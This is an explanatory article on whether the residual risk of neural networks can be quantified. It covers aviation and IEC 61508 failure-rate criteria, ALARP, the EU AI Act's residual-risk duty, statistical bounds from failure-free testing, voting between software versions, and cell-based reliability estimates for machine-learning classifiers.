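# Can the residual risk of a neural network be shown to be acceptably low?

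## Residual risk, and the levels that count as acceptable

Residual risk is the probability and severity of the harm that could still occur with every safeguard in place. No airliner, reactor or car has a residual risk of zero. Manufacturers and regulators therefore need an acceptance criterion, a stated level or rule for judging whether the remaining risk is tolerable, and evidence that a given machine meets it. In some industries the criterion is a number, such as one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. Engineers have long experience arguing that valves and relays meet such numbers, but have had more trouble doing so for software.

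A neural network is software whose behaviour comes from numerical weights, sometimes billions of them, rather than from rules written by a programmer. A training procedure adjusts the weights until the network does well on a large set of examples. Neural networks now steer driverless cars, read medical scans and, as large language models, answer questions and operate computers. Whether anyone can show with numbers that a system containing one is safe enough is still an open question, and part of the difficulty comes from the standard terms of safety engineering.

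### Failures, and how to count them

A hazard is a source of potential harm, such as high pressure in a vessel or a pedestrian in front of a car. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026), mature safety industries estimate how likely and how severe the harm from each hazard is, and they distinguish the inherent risk before any safeguard from the residual risk after it.

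*System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration to makers of large aircraft, defines a failure as an occurrence after which a part no longer functions as intended. A mistake in the design is an "error", which may cause a failure but does not count as one. The definition of failure works only if somebody has settled what the part is intended to do, which is easier for a valve than for a neural network. A network that mistakes a cyclist for a signpost has still computed exactly the function that its weights define. Its output is a failure only relative to an intention that perhaps nobody has written down in full.

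The right measure of failure depends on what the system does. For a system in continuous control of something dangerous, such as an aircraft's flight controls, engineers use a failure rate, the expected number of failures per hour, mile or other unit of exposure. For a protection system, which acts only when something else has gone wrong, *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) recommends the probability of failure on demand, the chance that the system fails when it is needed. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) reports that the requirement was 10⁻³ per demand at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with software in its main protection system. This figure can't be compared directly with 10⁻⁹ per hour, because the risk also depends on how often the system is needed. If a plant needs its protection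 system once in ten years, a system that fails on one demand in a thousand leaves, on average, one unprotected emergency in 10,000 years.

Both figures depend on where the program is used. Littlewood notes that the same operating system can be reliable at one site and unreliable at another, and that engineers cannot calculate a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another. The sites differ in their operational profile, the probability distribution of the inputs the system receives in real use. For example, a pedestrian detector that fails only in snow would have a failure rate of zero in Singapore but a worrying one in Oslo.

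### Chance in the world, and doubt about the rate

Software does not wear out, and a conventional program that fails on one input will fail on it again every time the same conditions recur. It may seem odd to speak of its probability of failure at all. Littlewood's answer is that the chance lies in the inputs: nobody knows when the next one that triggers a fault will arrive. If Q(x) is the probability that the operational profile assigns to input x, and r(x) is the chance that the program fails on x, then the probability of failure on a randomly arriving demand is

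p = Σ Q(x) r(x), summed over all inputs.

For a deterministic program, r(x) is always 0 or 1. A language model's output is usually partly random, so its r(x) can be anywhere from 0 to 1.

This p is a fact about the system and its surroundings, and the assessor does not know it. The assessor's doubt about p is a second uncertainty, and the two should be kept separate. Suppose one assessor is certain that p is 1 in 10,000. A colleague thinks it 99% likely that the program never fails and 1% likely that it fails once in every hundred demands. Both put the probability that the next demand fails at 1 in 10,000. But over 10,000 demands, the first assessor expects a 63% chance of at least one failure, while the colleague expects only a 1% chance, with about a hundred failures if the bad case is true. Five hundred demands without a failure would nearly rule out the colleague's bad case but would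 not change the first assessor's estimate. A claim that a system "meets 10⁻⁴" is therefore incomplete without a degree of confidence that p is that low.

### One in a billion flight hours

The best-known numerical criterion comes from civil aviation. The FAA limits the average probability per flight hour of a failure condition according to its severity. The limit is on the order of 10⁻⁵ for a major condition, 10⁻⁷ for a hazardous one, and 10⁻⁹ for a catastrophic one, which means multiple deaths and usually the loss of the aircraft.

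The last figure comes from a rough calculation that British regulators made in the 1960s while certifying Concorde. They took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and guessed that a tenth of these came from the aircraft's systems, which gave 10⁻⁷ per hour for all system-related catastrophes together. Analysing every hazard jointly against that total proved impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, 10⁻⁹ per hour.

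Littlewood and Strigini put the chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years at about 0.1. This follows if each aircraft flies about nine hours a day, or roughly 100,000 hours in 30 years, for a fleet total of 10⁸ hours. At 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, the expected number of failures is 0.1, and the probability of at least one is 1 − e⁻⁰·¹, or about 0.095. Littlewood and Strigini thought this a reasonable requirement because the system is one of many on board. If all hundred conditions were exactly at the limit, the expected number of catastrophes for the same fleet would be ten.

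The FAA qualifies these figures heavily and does not treat them as goals for the accident rate. Except in very narrow circumstances, no single failure may lead to catastrophe, however low its calculated probability. A calculated probability of 10⁻⁹ is also not enough if experience indicates that the condition can occur. The figure applies only to "statistically controllable" contributors to a hazard, a phrase that describes breakdowns of components with known failure rates far better than it describes design mistakes.

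The 10⁻⁹ requirement that Littlewood and Strigini quote excluded software faults. They saw no good reason to exempt software where engineers quantify the rest of the risk. For design errors in complex systems, the FAA's guidance instead uses what it calls development assurance. The developer identifies all the requirements, checks that they are complete and correct, and verifies that the design meets them, with more rigour where a malfunction would do more harm. This process can produce good software, but it doesn't measure how often that software will fail.

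### Safety integrity levels

Outside aviation, the general standard for safety-related electronics is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission. It sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels, each defined by a band of permitted failure probability. The bands use one scale for functions that act on demand and another for those that run continuously or face frequent demands.

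| Safety integrity level | Average probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

*SIL Calculations* (2024), training material from an industry group called The 61508 Association, shows how such numbers are calculated. In its example, three transmitters measure the pressure in a pipe, and two of them must agree. Duplicated electronics determine whether to shut off the flow, which either of two valves can do. Published failure rates for each part give a probability of failure on demand of 1.29 × 10⁻³, which is level 2. The probability rises to 3.39 × 10⁻³ when the calculation assumes that annual tests miss some faults and that more failures affect several channels at once.

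In the first total, the valves contribute 1.05 × 10⁻³ and the electronics that make the decision contribute only 1.9 × 10⁻⁶, about 0.15% of the whole. The electronics appear almost perfect because the method counts only random hardware failures. For software faults, the standard prescribes development techniques, which are stricter at higher levels, but doesn't require a calculated rate. A neural network would be part of the decision-making electronics, which add almost nothing to the total.

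The standard is now being revised to address this. The second edition is still current, and The 61508 Association expects the third in early 2027, according to its *Standards Development* page. A draft of the third edition's first part, on the website of the British standards body BSI, divides AI software into technology classes. The draft covers class I without further requirements, and class II only with extra requirements from a companion specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440.

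### As low as reasonably practicable, and as safe as a person

A fixed numerical limit gives a builder no reason to reduce risk further once the system meets it. English law also requires the operator to reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), meaning that any further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. Ladkin (2008) reports that the Health and Safety Executive, the British workplace safety regulator, uses IEC 61508 to judge whether a safety-critical system meets this requirement.

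In practice, ALARP applies between two levels of risk. For the British nuclear industry, Ziosi and colleagues say that a risk of death above 10⁻⁴ per plant-year is unacceptable and one below 10⁻⁶ is broadly acceptable. Between these levels, the operator has to weigh the cost of each possible safeguard against the risk it would remove. Suppose a second valve would halve a yearly risk of one death from 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁶. Over 40 years it would save 0.0002 of a life, worth £400 if the operator values a life at £2 million. The operator should fit the valve if it costs £500 but may refuse if it costs £500,000. This calculation requires estimates of the risk and of how much the safeguard would lower it, so ALARP does not help an assessor who has neither.

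Other criteria compare the new system with what it replaces. One such principle in European transport regulation, known by its French initials GAMAB, requires that a new system bring no more risk than the existing state of the art. The popular version for driverless cars is "at least as safe as a human driver". Human driving on American roads results in a little over one death per 100 million miles, or between 3 and 4 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour at an average of 30 miles an hour. This rate is several hundred times the aviation figure of 10⁻⁹, which covers only a single failure condition. It is less than four times the 10⁻⁷ that the Concorde regulators allowed for all system-related catastrophes together, though an airliner accident kills far more people than a car crash.

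A self-driving car could beat the average human record and still be worse than a sober driver in a new car, because that average includes drunk drivers and old cars without modern brakes. Baselines also change, and Ziosi and colleagues warn that when developers measure each new AI model against the last one, or against a competitor's, the absolute level of risk can rise gradually without being noticed. Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, mostly set capability thresholds rather than stating a tolerable probability of harm.

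### What European law asks for

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems to keep residual risk acceptable. These systems include AI in some regulated products and in listed uses such as biometric identification. Article 9(5) requires measures such that the residual risk from each hazard, and the overall residual risk, "is judged to be acceptable" (consolidated text, European Commission's *Article 9* page). The provider must eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, control those that remain where appropriate, and give the system's users information and, where appropriate, training.

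The article gives no numerical limit for acceptable risk and does not specify who judges whether a risk is acceptable. Paragraph 8 comes closest to a quantitative rule. It requires providers to test the system before it goes on the market, using "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" suited to the system's purpose. A provider must therefore commit to a threshold in advance, but the article does not specify whether it should be one failure in a hundred or one in a million.

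The duty also does not apply yet. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives 2 August 2026 as the original start date for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act. For AI under the product laws in Annex I, the original date was 2 August 2027. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in July 2026, moved the start to 2 December 2027 for the Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for AI under the Annex I laws. One reason it gives is that the technical standards explaining how providers can comply were delayed. Systems already on the market by those dates are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

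### Why a neural network makes the argument harder

The formula for p applies to a neural network as it does to any other program, so an assessor can still test a network statistically. But testing alone would take impossibly long to support a level like 10⁻⁹, and for conventional software, aviation relies on development assurance instead. Several parts of that assurance are weaker for a neural network.

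Development assurance begins with requirements that are complete and correct. For a braking controller, engineers can write down the deceleration they want at each speed. They can also write "detect every pedestrian", but nobody can define in terms of pixels which images contain one, which is largely why developers train a network for the job. The training examples stand in for the specification, but they cover only a tiny fraction of the possible images. Developers can still state and verify partial requirements, such as that an answer arrives within 50 milliseconds, but lives seldom depend on these.

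Faults are also harder to locate in a neural network. In conventional code, an engineer can usually trace a wrong output to particular lines and correct them. A network's wrong output comes from the joint effect of many weights, so there is no line to correct. Developers can add similar examples and retrain the network, or put a filter around it. Either may fix the case they saw, but developers still won't know how many related cases remain.

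A bridge that carries 40 tonnes will carry 39, but a neural network that handles one input correctly may fail on a similar one. Littlewood and Strigini observed that digital systems in general lack the bridge's continuity, and that their failures come from specific, non-obvious combinations of events, so networks differ from older software partly in degree. In practice, a reviewer can read conventional code, find the conditions at which its behaviour switches, and test on both sides of each. Reading a large network does not reveal these conditions, and an image classifier may change its answer after an alteration too small for a person to see.

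Littlewood argues that after a fix to an ordinary program, the conservative course is to treat the result as a new program and count only the failure-free operation since the fix, because a bad fix can do unlimited damage to reliability. The problem is worse for retrained networks. An engineer who changes two lines of conventional code can at least argue that most of the program cannot have been affected, but training a network on a few thousand new examples can change every weight. Repeating the old tests will show whether the new version still passes on those inputs, but there is no structural argument that the earlier record still applies to other inputs.

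## What a run without failures can prove

The best possible result of a test is no failures. Suppose each demand on a system has the same unknown probability p of causing a failure, regardless of what happens on the others. The chance of n demands in a row without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were 1 in 100, the system would handle 300 demands in a row correctly only about 5% of the time. An assessor who sees 300 demands without a failure can therefore reject a failure probability of 1 in 100 or higher, because a system that unreliable would pass the test at most 5% of the time.

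To get a confidence bound, the assessor picks a confidence level c and finds the p for which a clean run had a chance of only 1 − c:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 1 − c

Taking logarithms gives n = ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p). For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the upper bound on p is close to −ln(1 − c) / n. At 95% confidence, −ln 0.05 is 2.996, so after n tests without a failure the bound is about 3/n (the "rule of three"). At 99% it is about 4.6/n. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) uses the same multipliers for systems in continuous operation, with hours in place of demands.

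| Bound on p | Clean tests for 95% confidence | Clean tests for 99% confidence | Time for one machine at 95%, if each test lasts an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 299 | 459 | 12 days |
| 10⁻³ | 2,995 | 4,603 | 4 months |
| 10⁻⁴ | 29,956 | 46,050 | 3.4 years |
| 10⁻⁵ | 299,572 | 460,515 | 34 years |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3.0 million | 4.6 million | 340 years |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 46 million | 3,400 years |
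| 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | 460 million | 34,000 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3.0 billion | 4.6 billion | 340,000 years |

Showing that a failure rate is ten times lower takes ten times as much testing, while raising the confidence from 95% to 99% takes only about 50% more. The often-quoted figure of 275 million test miles for driverless cars comes from the same arithmetic. Similarly, a language model that gives no harmful answers on a 1,000-question benchmark could still give a harmful answer to about one question in 330.

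The 95% means that bounds calculated this way will be above the true p in at least 95% of assessments. To give a probability that this system's p is below the bound, an assessor also needs a prior, the probabilities given to the possible values of p before testing. In *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, Littlewood and Wright (1997) show that a prior treating all values from 0 to 1 as equally likely requires 4,602 clean demands for 10⁻³ at 99%, one fewer than the table. They also warn against treating a system that passes as if its p were known to be 10⁻³, because there is still a 1% chance that p is higher, and the bound does not limit how much higher.

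### After a failure

One failure makes the claim more expensive but does not rule it out. The assessor now looks for the p at which a run with at most one failure had a chance of only 1 − c:

(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 1 − c

If one of n demands fails, the 95% upper confidence bound on the probability of failure per demand rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n. For a bound of 10⁻³ at 99% confidence, Littlewood and Wright give a total of 6,636 demands with one failure, instead of 4,603 with none. With nine failures, the total would be about 18,800.

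These totals assume that nobody changes the program. In practice, a regulator won't license a reactor protection system with a known fault, so the developer has to fix it. If the assessor then treats the repaired program as new, the program needs another 4,603 clean demands. This ignores both the earlier successes and the earlier failure. A developer who repeats the test often enough will eventually pass. A system with p of exactly 10⁻³ has a 1% chance of passing each time, and a 63% chance of passing at least once in a hundred attempts.

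Littlewood and Wright instead propose counting the whole test record, including the demands handled before a failure. If the system fails on the first demand, it must then handle 6,634 in a row without failing. If it fails on the 1,000th, it must then handle 5,635, and if it fails on the last demand of the original test, only 2,033. Their rule assumes that the repair adds no new fault, an assumption that would be hard to justify for a retrained neural network.

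### Starting from ignorance

An operator may care less about p than about how long the system will keep working. Littlewood and Strigini therefore calculated the chance that a system with t₀ hours of failure-free operation would survive another t hours. If failures arrive at a constant rate λ, the chance of surviving t hours is exp(−λt). To represent ignorance of λ, they gave every possible rate equal weight. After t₀ hours without failure, Bayes' theorem turns this prior into a posterior density of t₀ exp(−λt₀), which favours low rates. Averaging the chance of survival over that density gives

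P(no failure in the next t hours) = ∫ exp(−λt) t₀ exp(−λt₀) dλ = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the probability is one half. A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failure, and about a 9% chance of running for another 10,000. To give a system even odds of running for another 10⁹ hours without failure, we must already have observed it run that long without failure.

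Littlewood and Strigini conceded that this prior is unrealistic, since assessors usually know something about how a system was built. So they also calculated how confident an assessor must be before a test to reach a given conclusion after it. In one of their examples, an assessor must give a system a 45.8% chance of lasting a million hours before the test begins in order to give it a 50% chance after 1,000 hours without failure. Nearly all the confidence therefore comes from the prior, which needs evidence of its own.

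### Ten billion hours

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli calculated how much testing the most demanding systems would need. Their example was a system with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a 10-hour mission, or 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, which is ten times stricter than the FAA's limit for a single catastrophic condition. A tester running one copy of such a system would wait 10¹⁰ hours on average to see a failure. Running several copies at once shortens the wait.

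| Copies on test | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Butler and Finelli noted that cost rarely allows more than ten copies of a fault-tolerant system. A test that stops at the first failure is also weak evidence, because if it is set to reject only 5% of systems that meet the requirement, it accepts more than half of those ten times worse. Waiting for three failures reduces that share to about 2%, but takes 342 years with 10,000 copies.

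A system that receives few inputs needs less testing, because it has fewer chances to fail during a mission. Butler and Finelli calculated the expected test time for the same requirement, assuming each test input takes a tenth of a second.

| Inputs received in operation | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 10 per second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 per second | 114,000 years |
| 1 per minute | 1,900 years |
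| 1 per hour | 31.7 years |
| 1 per day | 1.32 years |
| 1 per month | 16 days |

Digital flight controls take at least ten inputs a second, so they belong in the top row. Butler and Finelli considered the lower rows optimistic because slower systems usually need more computing time per input, and the tester must also check each answer.

Faster computers have since made much larger simulated tests possible. According to Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, the main doubt is then about the simulation itself and the test oracle, the program or person that decides whether each output is correct. The calculation requires the number of real failures, which can differ from the number reported. Ladkin's *Software, the Urn Model, and Failure* illustrates this with a blind person who draws balls from an urn and reports their colours at random. Even if every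 ball is white, about half the reports will be "black". A test oracle that overlooks failures is more dangerous, because it produces the failure-free record that everyone hopes for. If it misses half of the failures, the true bound is 6/n instead of 3/n.

### Extrapolating from repairs

Developers usually fix faults as they find them, so counting only the final clean run leaves out the earlier failures. A reliability growth model uses the whole history by fitting a curve to the times between successive failures, and it estimates the present or future failure rate from the trend. Littlewood and Strigini thought such models often gave accurate predictions, but only for fairly modest levels of reliability.

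Testing brings diminishing returns. In test data from a command and control system, total running time rose nearly twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, from 6,380 to 74,364 units, but the estimated mean time to the next failure rose less than fourfold, from 289 to 1,054 units.

Faults that cause frequent failures tend to be found early. The rest take longer to find, and removing each one improves reliability less. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. There is also evidence that the reliability of some large systems eventually levels off, when a repair becomes as likely to reduce it as to improve it.

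Butler and Finelli extrapolated anyway, using published data on six programs. In one, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.00077 over six successive versions, and they fitted a straight line to its logarithm. At ten inputs a second, their 10-hour requirement allows a failure probability of only 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. If the line continued that far, the developers would need to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Across the six programs, the estimates ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. Checking that the line does continue that far would require the testing that the model was meant to avoid.

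### Voting between separate versions

Hardware engineers build very reliable systems from less reliable parts by duplicating them, provided the parts fail independently. The software counterpart is to have separate teams write several versions of a program from the same specification, then take a majority vote. With three versions that each fail on a fraction p of inputs, independence would make the chance that at least two fail together

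3p² − 2p³ ≈ 3p²

If p is one in a million, this is 3 × 10⁻¹². At one input per second, the system would have about a 10⁻⁸ chance of failing in an hour. Yet testing each version to one in a million at 95% confidence would take only three million inputs without a failure, or five weeks. This much testing is enough only if we can assume that the versions fail independently. Without that assumption, Butler and Finelli show that the chance of failure in an hour could be anywhere from zero to about 1 in 100.

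John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that versions fail independently in the 1980s, using 27 versions of a program and a million inputs. Each version failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, but Butler and Finelli report that versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One reason is that programmers make similar mistakes. Littlewood and Strigini give another reason, which applies even if the teams work in complete isolation. Some inputs are harder than others, so one version's failure suggests that the input is difficult and that another version may fail on it too.

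Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each version fails on a random tenth of those and never on the rest. Each version then fails on one input in 1,000. If their failures were independent, two versions would fail together on one input in a million, but they do so on one in 10,000, a hundred times as often. For example, a person in dark clothes on an unlit road could be hard to detect for two pedestrian detectors from rival companies.

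A feasible test also cannot establish independence at these levels. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour. If the versions failed independently, a system of three would fail at a rate of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, but the true rate of coincident failures is 10⁻⁷ per hour. The system fails hundreds of times more often than calculated, yet a century of testing would probably not reveal a single coincident failure.

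Separate versions still help. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) cites Les Hatton's analysis of the Knight and Leveson data, which found that voting among three versions improved reliability by a factor of 5 to 9 over a single version. If the versions had failed independently, each on 0.07% of inputs, the factor would have been nearly 500.

### Where testing can support the claim

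Many safety systems have requirements modest enough for testing to demonstrate. At Sizewell B, the main protection system's probability of failure had to be no more than 10⁻³ per demand. The requirement was this modest partly because a simpler secondary system, with no software, could also shut down the reactor. Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, report that testers ran 5,000 simulated demands on the main system, slightly more than the 4,603 needed for 99% confidence. Littlewood and Strigini (2022), in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, say that statistical testing eventually demonstrated the requirement with high confidence.

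Reactor protection suits this method unusually well. Real demands are rare, but a simulator can produce thousands of them. The correct response is always to shut down the reactor, so the results are relatively easy to check. In the early 1990s, British nuclear guidelines did not allow claims of a failure probability below 10⁻⁴ per demand for safety-critical software. Supporting a claim of 10⁻⁴ at 99% confidence takes 46,050 demands without a failure, or 32 days of testing if each simulation lasts a minute.

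The limit on what anyone can demonstrate depends on the system and on how much testing its developer can do. Later writers often took Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper to set this limit at 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵, but Littlewood and Strigini rejected that reading in 2011.

For a very small program, a tester may be able to try every input. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) describes a test environment that ran and checked 320 cases per second on each processor core. At that speed, 32 cores could cover a program with three 8-bit integers and three on-off flags, about 134 million combinations, in under a day. Exhaustive testing leaves no statistical doubt, although the requirements or the oracle used to check the answers may still be wrong. A network that reads camera images has far too many possible inputs to test this way.

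### Whether software should have a number at all

Ashmore, who worked at Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, argues that engineers should estimate software reliability wherever they can, even roughly, because leaving it out distorts other decisions. In his example, a system fails if part C fails, or if a program and its mechanical backup both fail. Part C has a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ and the backup 10⁻². Some analysts give the program an absurdly low rate, such as 10⁻³¹, so C appears to cause almost all the risk and the money for improvements is spent there. But if the evidence supports only 10⁻² for the program, the program and backup together contribute 10⁻⁴, ten times as much as C. An estimate accurate to within a factor of ten would be enough to direct the money correctly. An operator who improves the wrong part also can't claim to have reduced the risk as low as reasonably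 practicable (ALARP).

Civil aviation takes the opposite approach. Its software standard, DO-178C, relies on development assurance and assigns no failure rate to software. Daniels and Tudor defend this policy by citing nearly 30 years of service under DO-178C and its predecessor. They know of no airliner lost in passenger service because software developed to the standard failed to implement its requirements correctly. This excludes cases where the requirements themselves were unsafe. They include the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes among those cases because the flight-control software did what its requirements specified, including pushing the nose down after a sensor failed.

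The safety record is impressive, but Littlewood and Strigini point out that appealing to it is itself a statistical argument, and a loose one. To support a claim about the next aircraft before it flies, Daniels and Tudor would need to show that earlier systems achieved 10⁻⁹ and that following the standard was the reason. Even then, the number of past projects would limit the conclusion. In their 1993 paper, Littlewood and Strigini calculated that if a development method has succeeded in all n previous projects, an assessor starting from ignorance should give the next one a probability of success of (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the next system would still have an 8% chance of missing its target.

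Littlewood and Strigini have the stronger argument. Development rigour is good evidence, but we can't call it sufficient without some estimate of how often it works. The aviation record also comes from conventional software, so it gives little support to claims about a neural network.

### Representative inputs and independent trials

All these calculations assume that the test inputs follow the operational profile, and an error in the profile can greatly weaken the result. In an example from Bishop and Povyakalo, a system passes 3,000 tests spread over five classes of demand, which gives a 95% bound of about 10⁻³. One class received only six tests because it was expected to make up 0.2% of real demands. If it turns out to make up 10.2%, the bound rises to 0.04, about 40 times as high, because six tests without a failure can't rule out a failure probability of 39% within that class. Adding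 300 tests of the rare class in advance would have kept the bound to about 2.2 × 10⁻³.

An assessor can correct for a rare class only after recognising that it exists. Daniels and Tudor imagine a program that fails on 29 February. If it starts running on 1 March 2016, it will run for about 35,000 hours without failure before it fails on 29 February 2020. They regard this as a flaw in the statistical model. Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, replies that the date is one of the program's inputs, and a test that covers only past dates is no basis for a claim about future ones. The reply is correct, but applying it requires the assessor to know all the inputs. Ladkin also recounts a trial in which a ship's radar stopped working when experimenters jammed GPS signals. The manufacturer had said that the radar did not use GPS, but one small component relied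 on GPS timing signals.

The trials must also be independent, with the same probability of failure each time. Software that keeps information from one run to the next can violate this. In another of Daniels and Tudor's examples, a program adds one to a counter each time it runs and fails when the counter exceeds 65,535, so it passes 65,535 tests in a row and fails the next. Ladkin avoids this problem by defining a trial as a run from a fixed starting state, which is realistic for a reactor protection system that resets after each shutdown. Software with memory can still meet these conditions if it regularly returns to a known state, because the assessor can treat the sequence of readings since the last reset as a single input. Meeting them is much harder for an operating system that runs for months. Ladkin and Littlewood argue that everything it receives between starting up and shutting down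 counts as one input, and that the same sequence is unlikely ever to occur again.

Test data for neural networks can fail this condition in a simpler way. Suppose a pedestrian detector makes no mistakes on 3,000 video frames, which appears to give a bound of 1 in 1,000 per frame. If the frames come from 100 short clips, and frames within a clip are so alike that the detector gets them all right or all wrong, the test amounts to only 100 trials and the bound is 3 in 100.

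## Testing, simulation and proof for a neural network before release

For a trained classifier, such as one that detects pedestrians in camera images, the failure probability is the chance that it mislabels the next input. Random testing estimates this directly, but most of the inputs tested are easy and common. Engineers can do better by testing different kinds of input separately, proving that some failures are impossible, or simulating dangerous situations more often than they occur in reality.

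### Dividing the inputs into cells

Suppose a developer divides a pedestrian detector's inputs into three cells. The developer estimates what share of real use falls in each cell, then what share of each cell's images the network gets wrong.

| Cell | Share of use | Share misclassified | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 0.900 | 0.0001 | 0.000090 |
| Night | 0.099 | 0.001 | 0.000099 |
| Snow | 0.001 | 0.2 | 0.000200 |
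| Total | 1.000 | | 0.000389 |

The products add up to the failure probability, about 1 in 2,600. Snow makes up only 0.1% of use but causes more than half of the failures. A random test of 10,000 images would include only about ten snowy ones, whereas a developer who tests each cell separately can collect several hundred. The result still depends on the shares of use in the first column. If snow makes up 1% of use instead of 0.1%, and the share of daylight falls to match, the failure probability rises to about 1 in 450, more than five times as high.

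Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) use the same sum with far smaller cells in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*. In their main example, a network sorts points on a one-by-one square into two classes, like red and green traffic lights.

They first measured the smallest distance between known points of different classes, which was 0.004013. They then divided the square into 62,500 cells with sides of 0.004, so that each cell should contain only one class. To estimate how often inputs would fall in each cell during use, they used kernel density estimation, which replaces every known point with a smooth bump and adds up the bumps. They multiplied the height of this sum at each cell's centre by the cell's area to get the cell's estimated share of inputs.

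Next they drew random points inside each cell and counted the network's mistakes, which requires knowing the right answer for each cell. If the known points in a cell all belong to one class, that class is the right answer. If they belong to both classes, the method counts everything in the cell as misclassified. If a cell has no known points, the method treats the network's most common answer there as correct. Finally, they multiplied the two estimates for each cell, added the products, and calculated an upper bound from the uncertainty in each estimate.

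| Data set | Error on test data | Estimated failure probability | 97.5% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main example | 1.80% | 0.489% | 0.490% |
| Sparse data | 8.00% | 0.829% | 0.832% |
| Dense data | 0.79% | 0.525% | 0.525% |

Dong and colleagues attribute the gap between the first two columns to the networks' robustness, meaning that small changes to an input rarely change the answer. But the method assumes that the data represent real use. If they do, the error on test data is itself a fair estimate of the failure probability. For the sparse data, that error is almost ten times the cell-based estimate and far above the upper bound. A likely reason is that the method records no mistakes in an empty cell if the network is consistently wrong throughout it. The upper bound allows for sampling noise but not for these missed mistakes.

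### From points to images

The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so nobody can test every cell when the input is an image. Dong and colleagues used a second network to compress each image into 8 or 16 numbers and estimated how use is distributed across that smaller space. They then tested noisy versions of the known images and weighted each image's result by that image's estimated share of use.

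They tried this on two image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). For each, they compared an ordinary network with one trained on images altered to mislead it, a method called adversarial training.

| Network | Error on test images | Estimated failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 2.35% | 0.047% |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 2.12% | 0.018% |
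| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 8.54% | 31.5% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 16.28% | 9.7% |

For CIFAR-10, the two measures give opposite rankings of the networks. The ordinary network makes half as many mistakes as the other on clean photographs, but three times as many when the method adds noise. The noise can change every pixel by up to a tenth of the full brightness range, with all such changes equally likely. Few cameras produce images like that, so the 31.5% is a poor forecast of what a user would see, but it shows that the ordinary network's good test score is fragile.

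Dong and colleagues also applied the method to a simulated underwater robot that inspects pipes and other equipment. They traced how a misclassified object could lead the robot too close to what it was inspecting. Given a safety target for the whole robot, they could then derive a maximum failure probability for the network. They proposed basing that target on the performance of human divers and remote operators, but noted that records of it may not exist. On a wheeled robot that recognises traffic signs, adversarial training cut the detection score on test images from 0.99 to 0.80, where 1 is perfect. They warned that this kind of accuracy loss can outweigh the gain in robustness.

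There is some evidence that the arithmetic works when the inputs are simple. For a medical decision tree with 11 inputs, the method gave about the same answer as an estimate from 100,000 random samples.

The full method depends on seven assumptions. The classes must be separated by a minimum distance that can be found from the data, and every input in a cell must share one correct label. The data must represent real use. Within each cell, the network must do better than random guessing, and all inputs must be equally likely. The errors in the separate estimates must be independent. For images, the main source of uncertainty must be the choice of which images to test.

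Dong and colleagues concede that independence is hard to justify, and that developers often collect training data in which rare categories are as well represented as common ones. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) goes further, arguing that collecting a truly random sample of images is generally infeasible. If so, the shares of use will often be the weakest part of the estimate.

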